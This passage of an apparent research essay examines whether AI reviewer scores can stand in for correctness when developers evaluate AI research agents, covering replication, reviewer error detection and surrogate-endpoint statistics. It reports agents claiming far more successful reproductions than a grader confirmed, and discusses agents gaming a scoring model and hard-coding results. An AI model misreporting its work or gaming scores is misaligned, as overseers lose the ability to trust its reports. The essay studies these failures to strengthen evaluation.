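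Deciding whether to adopt a change requires trial-level evidence. Schultzberg proves that neither of the last two claims implies the other. A score could pass the Prentice criterion in every comparison and still be useless for judging the next change, for instance because higher scores are associated with correct work in some comparisons and incorrect work in others.

### What counts as correct

For a mathematical paper, correctness can mean that the proof is valid. For an experimental paper, it could mean that the result reruns (the same code and data give the same numbers), that the claim replicates (a new experiment or new data gives the same finding), or that the conclusion follows from the data. A result can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a program accidentally trains a model on the test questions, the inflated score will rerun but won't replicate on new questions.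 A result can also replicate many times without supporting the broader conclusion that the authors draw from it.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a successful replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. By the most common test, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The researchers also applied twelve other published criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The method that gave the highest rate pooled the new data with the original data, so the original data counted as evidence for the finding being tested. A developer who chose the criterion after seeing the scores could pick whichever one made the scoring model look most accurate.

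### Measuring correctness without asking for approval

The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Translating a proof into that language is now quick, at least for a company with plenty of computing power. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that finding the proof took 88 hours and formalising and checking it took another 17. Reviewers still had to compare the Lean statement with the mathematical claim.

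They had to because Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is the one that anybody wanted. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem, that a continuous function $f$ on a non-empty compact set $K$ attains its maximum. In other words, one point $x$ does at least as well as every point $y$:

$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K : \; f(y) \le f(x)$$

A careless translation might swap the first two parts:

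$$\forall y \in K \;\; \exists x \in K : \; f(y) \le f(x)$$

This is true of any function, since $x$ can be $y$. Lean would accept a one-line proof, but the developer would have verified only a trivial statement.

Such mismatches also occur in serious projects. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) mention an OpenAI manuscript that requires a two-dimensional object, a condition missing from the Lean version, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. They collected 197 formal statements from 18 projects, and 110 of the statements didn't match their source. The best model they tested judged 82.7% of the statements correctly, while calling every statement a mismatch would have been right for 56%.

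Most machine-learning research has no proof to check, but a developer can rerun the experiments. The cost depends on how much of the paper they rerun. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports a cost of $1.67 per social-science paper for language-model agents to run a paper's existing analysis. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had agents reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers, at $12.21 per attempt. The startup SAI tried to reproduce all the claims in the papers chosen for talks at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The median cost was about $8,900 per paper, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026).

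A failed rerun doesn't prove that the paper is wrong. The best agent in *RECLAIM* reproduced only 41% of the papers whose authors had released everything it needed. In 76 of the 400 attempts, agents followed the method faithfully and still missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent was at fault or the result varies with the random seed and the hardware. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 tables and figures. Of the 85 checks that didn't succeed, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, often because they had already explained what outsiders couldn't rerun.

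A successful rerun can be just as misleading. Dong and colleagues point out that some scripts merely reprint numbers saved earlier. Others run properly but don't do what the paper describes. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 87 papers with their code and found 609 discrepancies. Machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect. So a developer who relies on reruns should also have a person or an AI system read the code.

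Replication uses new evidence, so it catches errors that a rerun repeats, but it is slow. The replications of those 164 papers were part of the SCORE programme. According to The New York Times (2026), SCORE began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers, though they also did much other work. Of 1,500 eligible papers, they started work on 198 and finished 164. They chose papers partly by feasibility, so the success rate may not hold for research that is hard to repeat. Replication is also noisy, since a true claim can fail to replicate by chance or because the new experiment differs in some way that matters.

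Planting errors in sound papers and checking whether reviewers or scoring models notice them takes much less work. The planted mistakes are known, though the original papers may contain others. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents a benchmark of known errors, and one AI verifier now finds 99% of them. But people plant only the mistakes they can think of, and a research agent may make stranger ones. A reviewer who catches every swapped sign could still miss an experiment that tests the wrong thing.

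Another option is to use research that other people have finished but that the scoring model hasn't seen. The developer knows the results and has the model predict them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses benchmark results this way, with the model predicting which of two ideas did better on a public leaderboard. This saves the developer the expense of running experiments. But ideas that failed often go unpublished, so the sample overrepresents ideas that worked.

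It is also hard to be sure that the model hasn't seen the answers. *ForeSci* (2026) turns off web search and supplies only papers from before a cutoff date, but this can't remove what a model learnt in training. Developers don't always publish when their training data ends. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examines four models released in 2026, and only one came with a stated date. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) recommends the safer method of freezing and timestamping the model and its predictions before the papers appear, though the developer then has to wait for the papers.

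Finally, a developer can ask non-specialists to judge an agent's answers to questions that specialists have already answered. This imitates a future in which agents know more than their reviewers. The method takes a lot of specialists' time, and specialists can all be wrong together, as the physicists who believed in the aether were. It works best when the specialists know something that the reviewers can't see, such as how the experiment came out, because otherwise it only compares one group's approval with another's.

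None of these measures works for every kind of research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly measure the answer to some important questions, such as whether a very capable AI system is safe to deploy.

### Circular labels

The easiest mistake is to let the same people judge both approval and correctness. Suppose 30 of 100 reports have a bug visible only in the code. Reviewers who read only the text approve 60 reports, 18 of which have the bug. If the developer then asks the same reviewers which reports are correct, they will name the same 60. A model that predicts their approval perfectly will appear 100% accurate, although 30% of the reports it recommends are wrong.

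Using different reviewers helps less if they all read the same text and skip the same code. Conference decisions and prizes have the same problem. *Proof of Time* (2026) treats peer-review awards as a signal of research excellence. Awards are a fine outcome for a study that aims to predict awards, but they are less suitable for measuring correctness because award committees rarely rerun the experiments.

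Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, show that a score and a label can agree because they use the same text, even when the score doesn't predict correctness. They computed a score from the first 50 characters of a model's answer and compared it with a proxy label computed from the same characters. The score ranked answers by the label far better than by correctness, where it did no better than chance. When both the score and the label used at least 120 characters, most of this gap disappeared. They recommend that anyone validating a score state what text the score and the label each use, and what the label is meant to represent.

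In research, the correctness label should draw on evidence the scoring model didn't have, such as code, logs and fresh runs. In *RECLAIM*, a language model graded each attempt from its logs and outputs, and treated the agent's report as unverified. Agents claimed 128 successful reproductions in total, but the grader confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 successes, and the grader confirmed 10.

Labels from a language model need particular care when that model is closely related to the one being tested. In *LeanReviewBench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed the answers, and a person decided the cases where its confidence was low. The top-scoring model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol may well be the best model, but some of its lead could come from its similarity to Astra.

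### Fixing the class of changes

Trial-level evidence comes from past changes, so the developer has to decide which past changes resemble the next one. Pooling them all gives a larger sample, but it can also produce a strong correlation when there is none within any one class of change. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes, which for a research agent might be edits to its instructions and switches of the underlying model. Suppose the edits lower both the score and correctness by 3 units on average, and the switches raise both by 3. Within each class, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1.

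Pooling the classes adds 9 to both variances, because the averages lie 3 units either side of zero, and creates a covariance of 9. The share of variation in the effects on correctness that the effects on the score explain is then

$$R^2 = \frac{9^2}{(1+9)(1+9)} = 0.81$$

This looks like an excellent surrogate only because the score separates the switches from the edits, and the switches went better. The score would not help a developer choose between two edits.

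The developer should therefore define the class by how the changes work before seeing any results. Without a fixed definition, the developer could easily find some grouping of twenty past changes in which the score happened to do well, and then think of a reason for it. If a new change doesn't clearly belong to the class, the developer should check its reports properly.

### A protocol for papers whose experiments can be rerun

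The protocol below is for the developer with 1,000 reports a week, and its numbers are illustrative. Rerunning an agent's own reports is easier than rerunning strangers' papers, because the developer can require the agent to supply its code, its software environment and a single command for each result. Dong and colleagues ask human authors for much the same, along with the expected output, tolerance and running time. The developer chooses which result to check by following *RECLAIM*, which picks the experiment that needs the fewest resources but still supports the paper's central claim.

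The scoring model must stay the same throughout. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a system whose papers were rated comparable to human work 14% of the time by one judging model and 82% of the time by another.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to adopt a change to the research agent because it raises predicted approval |
| Changes covered | Edits to the agent's instructions or to the order of its steps. The underlying model stays the same, and nobody trains the agent on the score |
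| Research covered | Machine-learning papers that compare a method with a baseline, where repeating the main comparison takes at most 8 GPU-hours in total |
| Surrogate | The average of five scores from one AI reviewer, which receives only the finished paper. Its version and prompt stay frozen |
| True outcome | The main comparison holds up in a rerun, and the code does what the paper describes |
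| Result to check | The cheapest experiment that supports the central claim. A separate model picks it by a written rule before anyone computes a score |
| Pass mark | Run the method and the baseline with five new random seeds each. The average improvement must be at least half the reported one, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero |
| Failed runs | Repeat once in the agent's original software environment. A second failure counts as incorrect |
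| Code check | An auditing model compares every paper with its code. Engineers repeat the comparison for 240 random papers, without seeing the scores or which version wrote them |
| Sample | 12 changes, with 100 reports from the agent with each change and 100 without it, on randomly assigned tasks: 2,400 reports in all |
| Cost | At most $38,400 of computing at $2 per GPU-hour, and 12 weeks of engineers' time at 20 papers a week |
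| Precision | The effect of each change on the pass rate, to within about 14 percentage points. One change alone would tell the developer little |
| Harms to count separately | Invented or hard-coded results, and test data used in training |
| Outside the protocol | Novelty, importance, whether broader conclusions follow, new underlying models, and any agent trained on the score |
| Later verification | Once the score is in use, rerun 20 random reports a week |

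## How well reviewers and predictions of reviewers detect errors

The protocol needs 12 weeks of engineers' time, but a developer can learn a lot before running it from existing studies of the two links. Most test either whether reviewers catch errors or whether a model's scores match reviewers' scores.

### Human reviewers and planted errors

The BMJ, a leading medical journal, tested its own reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials. They sent the papers one at a time, with the journal's usual guidance, to reviewers who knew the papers were part of a study. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, others received a self-taught course, and a control group got no training.

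*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis by the same team, covers all 607 reviewers. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so quite a few reviewers probably found one major error or none. Reviewers found about one of the five minor errors.

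Training slightly and temporarily improved reviewers' detection of errors. On the second paper, two to three months after the training, the control group found 2.13 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14. About six months later, the gaps had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

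Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten trials, also concludes that training may slightly improve error detection, with trained reviewers finding 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained ones 2.7. These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers and match those for the third paper of the BMJ trial, so they are almost certainly the same evidence rather than independent confirmation.

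The trial may underestimate how well reviewers can detect errors, because they had no stake in the outcome and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages overstate how well reviewers as a group perform. Even if reviewers can do much better than the trial suggests, a paper that has passed one review of this kind could easily contain several major errors.

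### Agreement between human reviewers

If two groups of reviewers disagree about a paper, at least one of their verdicts is a poor guide to it. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) measured such disagreement at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. They assigned 10% of the submissions to two independent committees that didn't know about each other.

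The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with errors. The organisers later asked the chairs about the disputed papers, and 48% of the responses described a borderline paper. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, each for a flaw the conference considered fatal. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

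The experiment also puts a ceiling on how closely approval can track correctness. The two committees' average final scores correlated at 0.586. Since the organisers split the reviewers at random, the luck of the draw can't be related to whether a paper is correct. A single committee's score therefore can't correlate with correctness, or with any other fixed property of the paper, by more than

$$\sqrt{0.586} \approx 0.77$$

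Averaging the scores of two committees would raise the upper limit on the correlation to about 0.86. The real correlation is probably much lower, because reviewers also agree about things like novelty and good writing.

### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

Approval is an even weaker guide when reviewers judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with ideas that experts had already rated, some written by researchers and others by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, from a topic the researcher had chosen. Each researcher carried out the idea and wrote a short paper, which took 103 hours on average. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

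| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after | 24 AI ideas, before | 24 AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI's ideas scored significantly higher on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower on every measure, though with so few projects those differences could be due to chance. The drop in scores was significantly larger for the AI's ideas. Ratings before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated, and among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

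The first reviewers had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a paper would deserve acceptance anywhere if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. They also rarely commented on details such as missing baselines or the amount of computing needed, which became obvious once the experiments had been run. Six of the AI's proposals included studies with human raters that the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but the result holds when those six are excluded.

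The second set of ratings still measures approval, although the raters had seen the results. All the ideas were about prompting language models, so other fields may differ. Even so, this is a real case of a measure that seems to fail the Prentice criterion. The effectiveness rating for human ideas stayed at 4.8, while the rating for AI ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1, so the same initial rating probably meant different things depending on who had the idea.

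### AI reviewers and planted errors

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested AI reviewers the way the BMJ tested human reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 systems on them. Litvak used a language model to check whether each system's comments matched the planted errors, then spot-checked the results. The first batch of errors was too easy to find, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting important information.

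The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors for about $0.30 per paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. Of the two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink caught 57 for about $50 per paper, and Reviewer3 caught 30, the fewest of any system. The sample is too small for differences of a few errors to mean much.

Together, the 11 systems caught 93 errors. The seven that every system missed were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the authors had reported all their measures. Without those statements, a careful reader would wonder whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only the flattering ones, but no system raised this concern. This is a problem for developers because a research agent that leaves out its failed runs produces the same kind of gap.

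Pooling clearly helps, but much less than it would if the systems missed errors independently. In that case, all 11 would miss the same error about 1 time in 6,500 (the product of their miss rates), but they all missed 7 in 100. Rerunning the same model three times didn't uncover further errors. The protocol's five scores from one AI reviewer will therefore smooth out noise, but they probably won't reflect errors that the model tends to miss.

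Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a larger test on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent for the models to have seen in training. They made three copies of each paper and planted 357 errors in total. The errors were of four types: misrepresented citations, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general problems such as a method that doesn't match the results. They ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a number in the abstract that differs from the main text in the second decimal place, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

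The table gives the percentage of errors each system detected, with astrophysics first and machine learning second. The three plain models and Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, worked from a 978-line prompt specifying what to check. Skepthical is the team's own system, which combines models from three companies with tools for checking the models' findings.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
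|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / – | 53 / – | 50 / – | 51 / – | 41 / – |
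| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 0 / 0 | 7 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |

Detection rates depended heavily on the prompt. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee's report, Claude Code's detection rate fell to 29% in astrophysics and 34% in machine learning. Gemini's fell to 12% and 11%, while GPT-5.5's was still 60% and 64%. A developer who asks a model for a general conference-style review may therefore get much less error-checking than the model can do.

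In astrophysics papers, citation errors were the hardest to detect, and reading the cited papers helped. Skepthical has to fetch those papers, while Claude Code could have fetched them but never did. Skepthical had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, probably because the models had already learned that literature.

OpenReviewer-8B's result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on predicted approval. The model learnt to write like human reviewers from about 79,000 conference reviews, yet it found almost none of the errors, even in its own field. Its small size may be to blame rather than its training, but either explanation could also apply to AlphaResearch's reward model, which is about the same size and learnt from the same kind of data.

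The best AI reviewers' detection rates of 70% or 80% are not directly comparable with the BMJ reviewers' 29%, because the papers and the errors were different and neither benchmark gave its papers to human reviewers. The AI figures will also go out of date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. In Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's benchmark, one verifier finds 99% of the errors, which shows how much the result depends on the system and the errors.

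Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones that occur naturally. Litvak spread the errors across many categories, but real papers may have more of the kinds that AI systems miss. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors with a definite location in the paper and did not include missing controls or inadequate experiments, which often determine whether a conclusion follows from the data.

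### False alarms

Litvak didn't measure how often the systems flagged things that weren't wrong. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, so around 440 comments were about something else. Some of those will identify genuine flaws in the original papers, and others will be wrong.

A developer can't tell how useful an AI reviewer is without knowing how often it flags sound reports. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 weekly reports contain a serious error and the reviewer flags 71% of them, or 213. If it also flags 5% of the 700 sound reports, that adds 35, and 86% of all flagged reports are flawed. If it flags 60% of the sound reports, that adds 420, and only 34% of all flagged reports are flawed, which is only slightly more than the 30% staff would find by opening reports at random.

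Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms by running each system on copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's rates were only 2.8% and 4.0%, but the team judged the mathematical complaints with Skepthical's own mathematics module. This is a version of the circular-label problem, and it makes Skepthical's rates hard to compare with the others.

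A false-alarm rate of this kind is the share of complaints that are false. The developer needs the share of sound reports that a system would reject, which can be high even when the false-alarm rate is low. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and only about three of the 106 were clearly false. Most of the rest may be correct but minor. A rule that rejected any paper with a complaint would probably have rejected nearly all 15 papers.

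### Noticing an error and marking the work down

Both benchmarks measure what the systems mentioned in their comments, whereas predicted approval is a score. A reviewer can describe an error accurately and still give the paper a good score.

Some of the BMJ's reviewers did something similar. In all three papers, the error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, which undermines the comparison between treatments that a trial is designed to make. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers had spotted it, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject them. Reviewers in the second group who spotted this major error still thought the paper worth publishing, perhaps after revision.

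Reviewers can also become harsher without finding more errors. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group, even though the difference in errors found was no longer significant. Rejection was the right answer for papers this bad, so the course improved the reviewers' specificity, the share of incorrect work that they reject. But the trial included no sound papers, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have looked perfect, and the trial couldn't measure sensitivity, the share of correct work that reviewers approve.

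A developer can fairly easily test whether a scoring model detects errors by scoring each paper several times with a planted error and several times without it, then measuring how far the average falls. If an invalid experiment lowers a paper's score by 0.2 points and an awkward abstract lowers it by 0.5, the score mostly measures the abstract, even if the written comments are good. The test should also include sound papers with harmless edits, to check that the score doesn't fall whenever the text changes.

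### Predicted approval and human approval

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI scores correlated with each other at 0.49, but with human scores at only 0.15. With 60 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with human scores runs from about −0.11 to 0.39. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, against 4.3 for the human reviewers. Rewriting papers with a language model raised the AI scores further.

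Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predicted the conference's decisions. They used a detector to identify AI-written reviews that people had submitted, and analyzed the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review. The average human score had an AUC of 0.822, meaning that a randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time. The average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

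The gap probably exaggerates the difference in skill. Only 21% of the conference's reviews were AI-written, so the human average usually includes more scores and is less noisy. The people who decided the outcome had also read the reviews, so we can't use it to judge which kind of score better tracks correctness. The comparison is still a fair enough test of how well AI scores predict approval, and they did worse than human scores.

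A model may choose the same answer as people but for different reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected the specific reasons that human experts gave for preferring one answer to another, and checked how many of those reasons 19 language models also gave. In one example, the task was to write short advertisements for a product called Tips. The experts noted that the losing answer left out the product's name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same winner as the experts, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the emojis instead. Across the whole test, even the best models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

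A model like o3-mini predicts approval well as long as emojis and good answers appear together. The prediction fails once an agent learns to add emojis without improving the answers. A developer should therefore compare the reasons as well as the scores, at least for a sample of reports.

### Agreement between AI reviewers

AI reviewers can agree because they share biases. Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers' errors therefore cancel out less than people's do. If five reviewers make independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to 20% of one reviewer's. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 50%.

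The correlations themselves suggest that AI reviewers share something that people don't. Suppose that AI reviewers and human committees all respond to the same quality in a paper, each with some independent noise. If two AI reviewers correlate at 0.49 and two human committees at 0.586, as they did at NeurIPS, then AI and human scores should correlate at about

$$\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.586} \approx 0.54$$

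Baumann and colleagues found 0.15. The calculation is rough because it mixes two conferences, but the shortfall is large. The AI reviewers might all favor a certain style, or they might be detecting real errors that people miss. Either could explain their agreement, so it is weak evidence of correctness until somebody checks the papers.

### The arithmetic of two links

Even if actual approval has a correlation of 0.7 with both predicted approval and correctness, the correlation between predicted approval and correctness can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. A correlation of 0.7 is already close to the ceiling of 0.77 for a single committee.

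If predicted approval has a correlation of 0.7 with human approval, and human approval has a correlation of 0.7 with correctness, the correlation between predicted approval and correctness can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Each correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.7 corresponds to about 45.6°. The two angles can cancel, which gives 0° and a correlation of 1, or add up to about 91.1°, which gives a correlation of −0.02.

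To see what this means in practice, imagine that reviewers' ratings $A$ depend on a paper's correctness $C$ and on its polish $P$, which are unrelated to each other and measured on the same standard scale:

$$A = 0.7\,C + 0.71\,P$$

A model that detects only polish will correlate with the ratings at 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.70 of a model that detects only correctness. A developer who compared the two on how well they predict reviewers would therefore choose the model that detects polish, even though its correlation with correctness is 0 and the other model's is 1.

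The product of the two correlations, 0.49, equals the correlation between the model's scores and correctness only if the scores have no linear relationship with correctness after controlling for the human ratings. The polish model violates this condition because, among papers with the same rating, the more polished ones are less likely to be correct.

Stronger links would narrow the range. If both correlations were 0.9, the third would be at least 0.62, but a single NeurIPS committee can't reach 0.9. With Baumann and colleagues' 0.15 for the first link and 0.7 for the second, the range is −0.60 to 0.81. Those AI reviewers could therefore judge correctness better than the people they disagree with, or much worse. To find out which, the developer needs scores and correctness checks for the same reports.

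## Comparing two research systems by their approval rates

Suppose a developer replaces its research agent, and the share of reports that reviewers approve rises from 60.25% to 62%. The new agent may still be less accurate than the old one, because reviewers approve some incorrect reports and reject some correct ones, and they may make these mistakes more often with one agent than with the other. The same can happen when a scoring model judges the reports.

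### A less accurate agent with a higher approval rate

In this invented example, 65% of the old agent's reports and 60% of the new agent's are correct. Reviewers approve 90% of correct reports from either agent. They approve 5% of the old agent's incorrect reports and 20% of the new agent's. The counts below assume that each agent writes 2,000 reports.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 1,300 | 1,200 |
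| Correct reports that reviewers approve | 1,170 | 1,080 |
| Incorrect reports | 700 | 800 |
| Incorrect reports that reviewers approve | 35 | 160 |
| Approval rate | 60.25% | 62% |
| Correct share of approved reports | 97.1% | 87.1% |

The new agent loses 90 approvals because it writes fewer correct reports, but gains 125 from incorrect reports that reviewers approve. About one in eight approved reports is now wrong, compared with one in 34 before.

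This can happen even if reviewers aren't biased towards the new agent. Suppose they approve 2% of reports with an obvious error and 32% of reports with only subtle errors. If 10% of the old agent's incorrect reports contain only subtle errors, reviewers will approve 5% of its incorrect reports. If 60% of the new agent's incorrect reports contain only subtle errors, they will approve 20%. The rate rises because the new agent makes a different mix of errors, even though reviewers respond to each kind of error as before.

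### The Prentice criterion

Statisticians have studied the medical version of this problem for decades. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. He gave conditions that researchers could check with data when the outcome is the time until a patient falls ill or dies. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restated these conditions for yes-or-no outcomes.

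Let $C = 1$ if a report is correct, let $A = 1$ if reviewers approve it, and let $V$ be the version of the agent that wrote it. The main condition is the Prentice criterion:

$$P(C=1 \mid A, V) = P(C=1 \mid A)$$

In words, once you know the verdict on a report, knowing which agent wrote it doesn't help you predict whether it is correct. The verdict must also tell you something about correctness:

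$$P(C=1 \mid A) \neq P(C=1)$$

Prentice also had to exclude treatments that change a surrogate in ways that cancel out and leave the average outcome the same, but this can't happen when the surrogate is a yes-or-no verdict.

If both conditions hold, the difference in correctness between the agents is a fixed multiple of the difference in approval:

$$P(C=1 \mid \text{new}) - P(C=1 \mid \text{old}) = k\,\big[P(A=1 \mid \text{new}) - P(A=1 \mid \text{old})\big]$$

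Here $k$ is the share of approved reports that are correct minus the share of rejected reports that are correct. When $k$ is positive, the agent with the higher approval rate is more accurate. Numerical scores are less convenient, since Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions match his own definition exactly only for yes-or-no measurements.

The two agents violate the criterion, because an approved report is 97.1% likely to be correct if the old agent wrote it and 87.1% likely if the new one did.

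Even a sensible surrogate may not meet the criterion. Prentice considers using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer in place of death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women with it are equally likely to die of it whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. Reviewers face a similar trade-off, since more lenient reviewers reject fewer correct reports but approve more incorrect ones, and how many of each depends on the agent.

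Prentice called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates for this reason. He cited a large trial that improved people's blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his criteria foundational but the standard they set probably unrealistic.

### The proportion of the effect explained

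It is also hard to show that a surrogate meets the criterion. The usual test is to adjust for the surrogate and look for a remaining effect of the treatment on the outcome. The surrogate fails if researchers find one, but they may miss a remaining effect because the trial was too small.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

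$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\tau_{\text{adj}}}{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the treatment's effect on the true outcome and $\tau_{\text{adj}}$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. With a perfect surrogate, $\tau_{\text{adj}}$ is 0, so the proportion is 1.

Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, that followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. Of the men on the drug, 6.9% had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% of those on placebo. Adjusting for the men's cholesterol after one year reduced the estimated effect from −0.261 to −0.131 in log odds, so cholesterol explained about 50% of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%, which they considered too wide to be useful.

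The estimate is imprecise because it divides one uncertain number by another. Freedman and colleagues calculate that even if a surrogate explains all of a treatment's effect, researchers can't count on showing that it explains at least half unless that effect is about four times its standard error. In the protocol for the developer with 1,000 reports a week, each change's effect on correctness has a margin of error of about 14 points, so one change would have to move correctness by nearly 30 points, which few edits to an agent's instructions will do.

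The number is also hard to interpret. It depends on the scale researchers use to express the effect, and Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the same results yield 50% on one scale and 73% on another. Random noise in the surrogate also lowers it. A single cholesterol reading is an imprecise measure of a man's usual level, so adjusting for it would leave some of the drug's effect unexplained even if the drug worked entirely through cholesterol. Noise in a single AI reviewer score lowers the number in the same way.

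The share of a difference in correctness that approval "explains" isn't a true proportion, since it can be negative or greater than 1. In the example of the two agents, a simple linear adjustment for the verdict increases the new agent's deficit in correctness from 5 points to 6.3. The share explained is therefore −27%, and the minus sign is a useful warning.

### How the surrogate paradox arises

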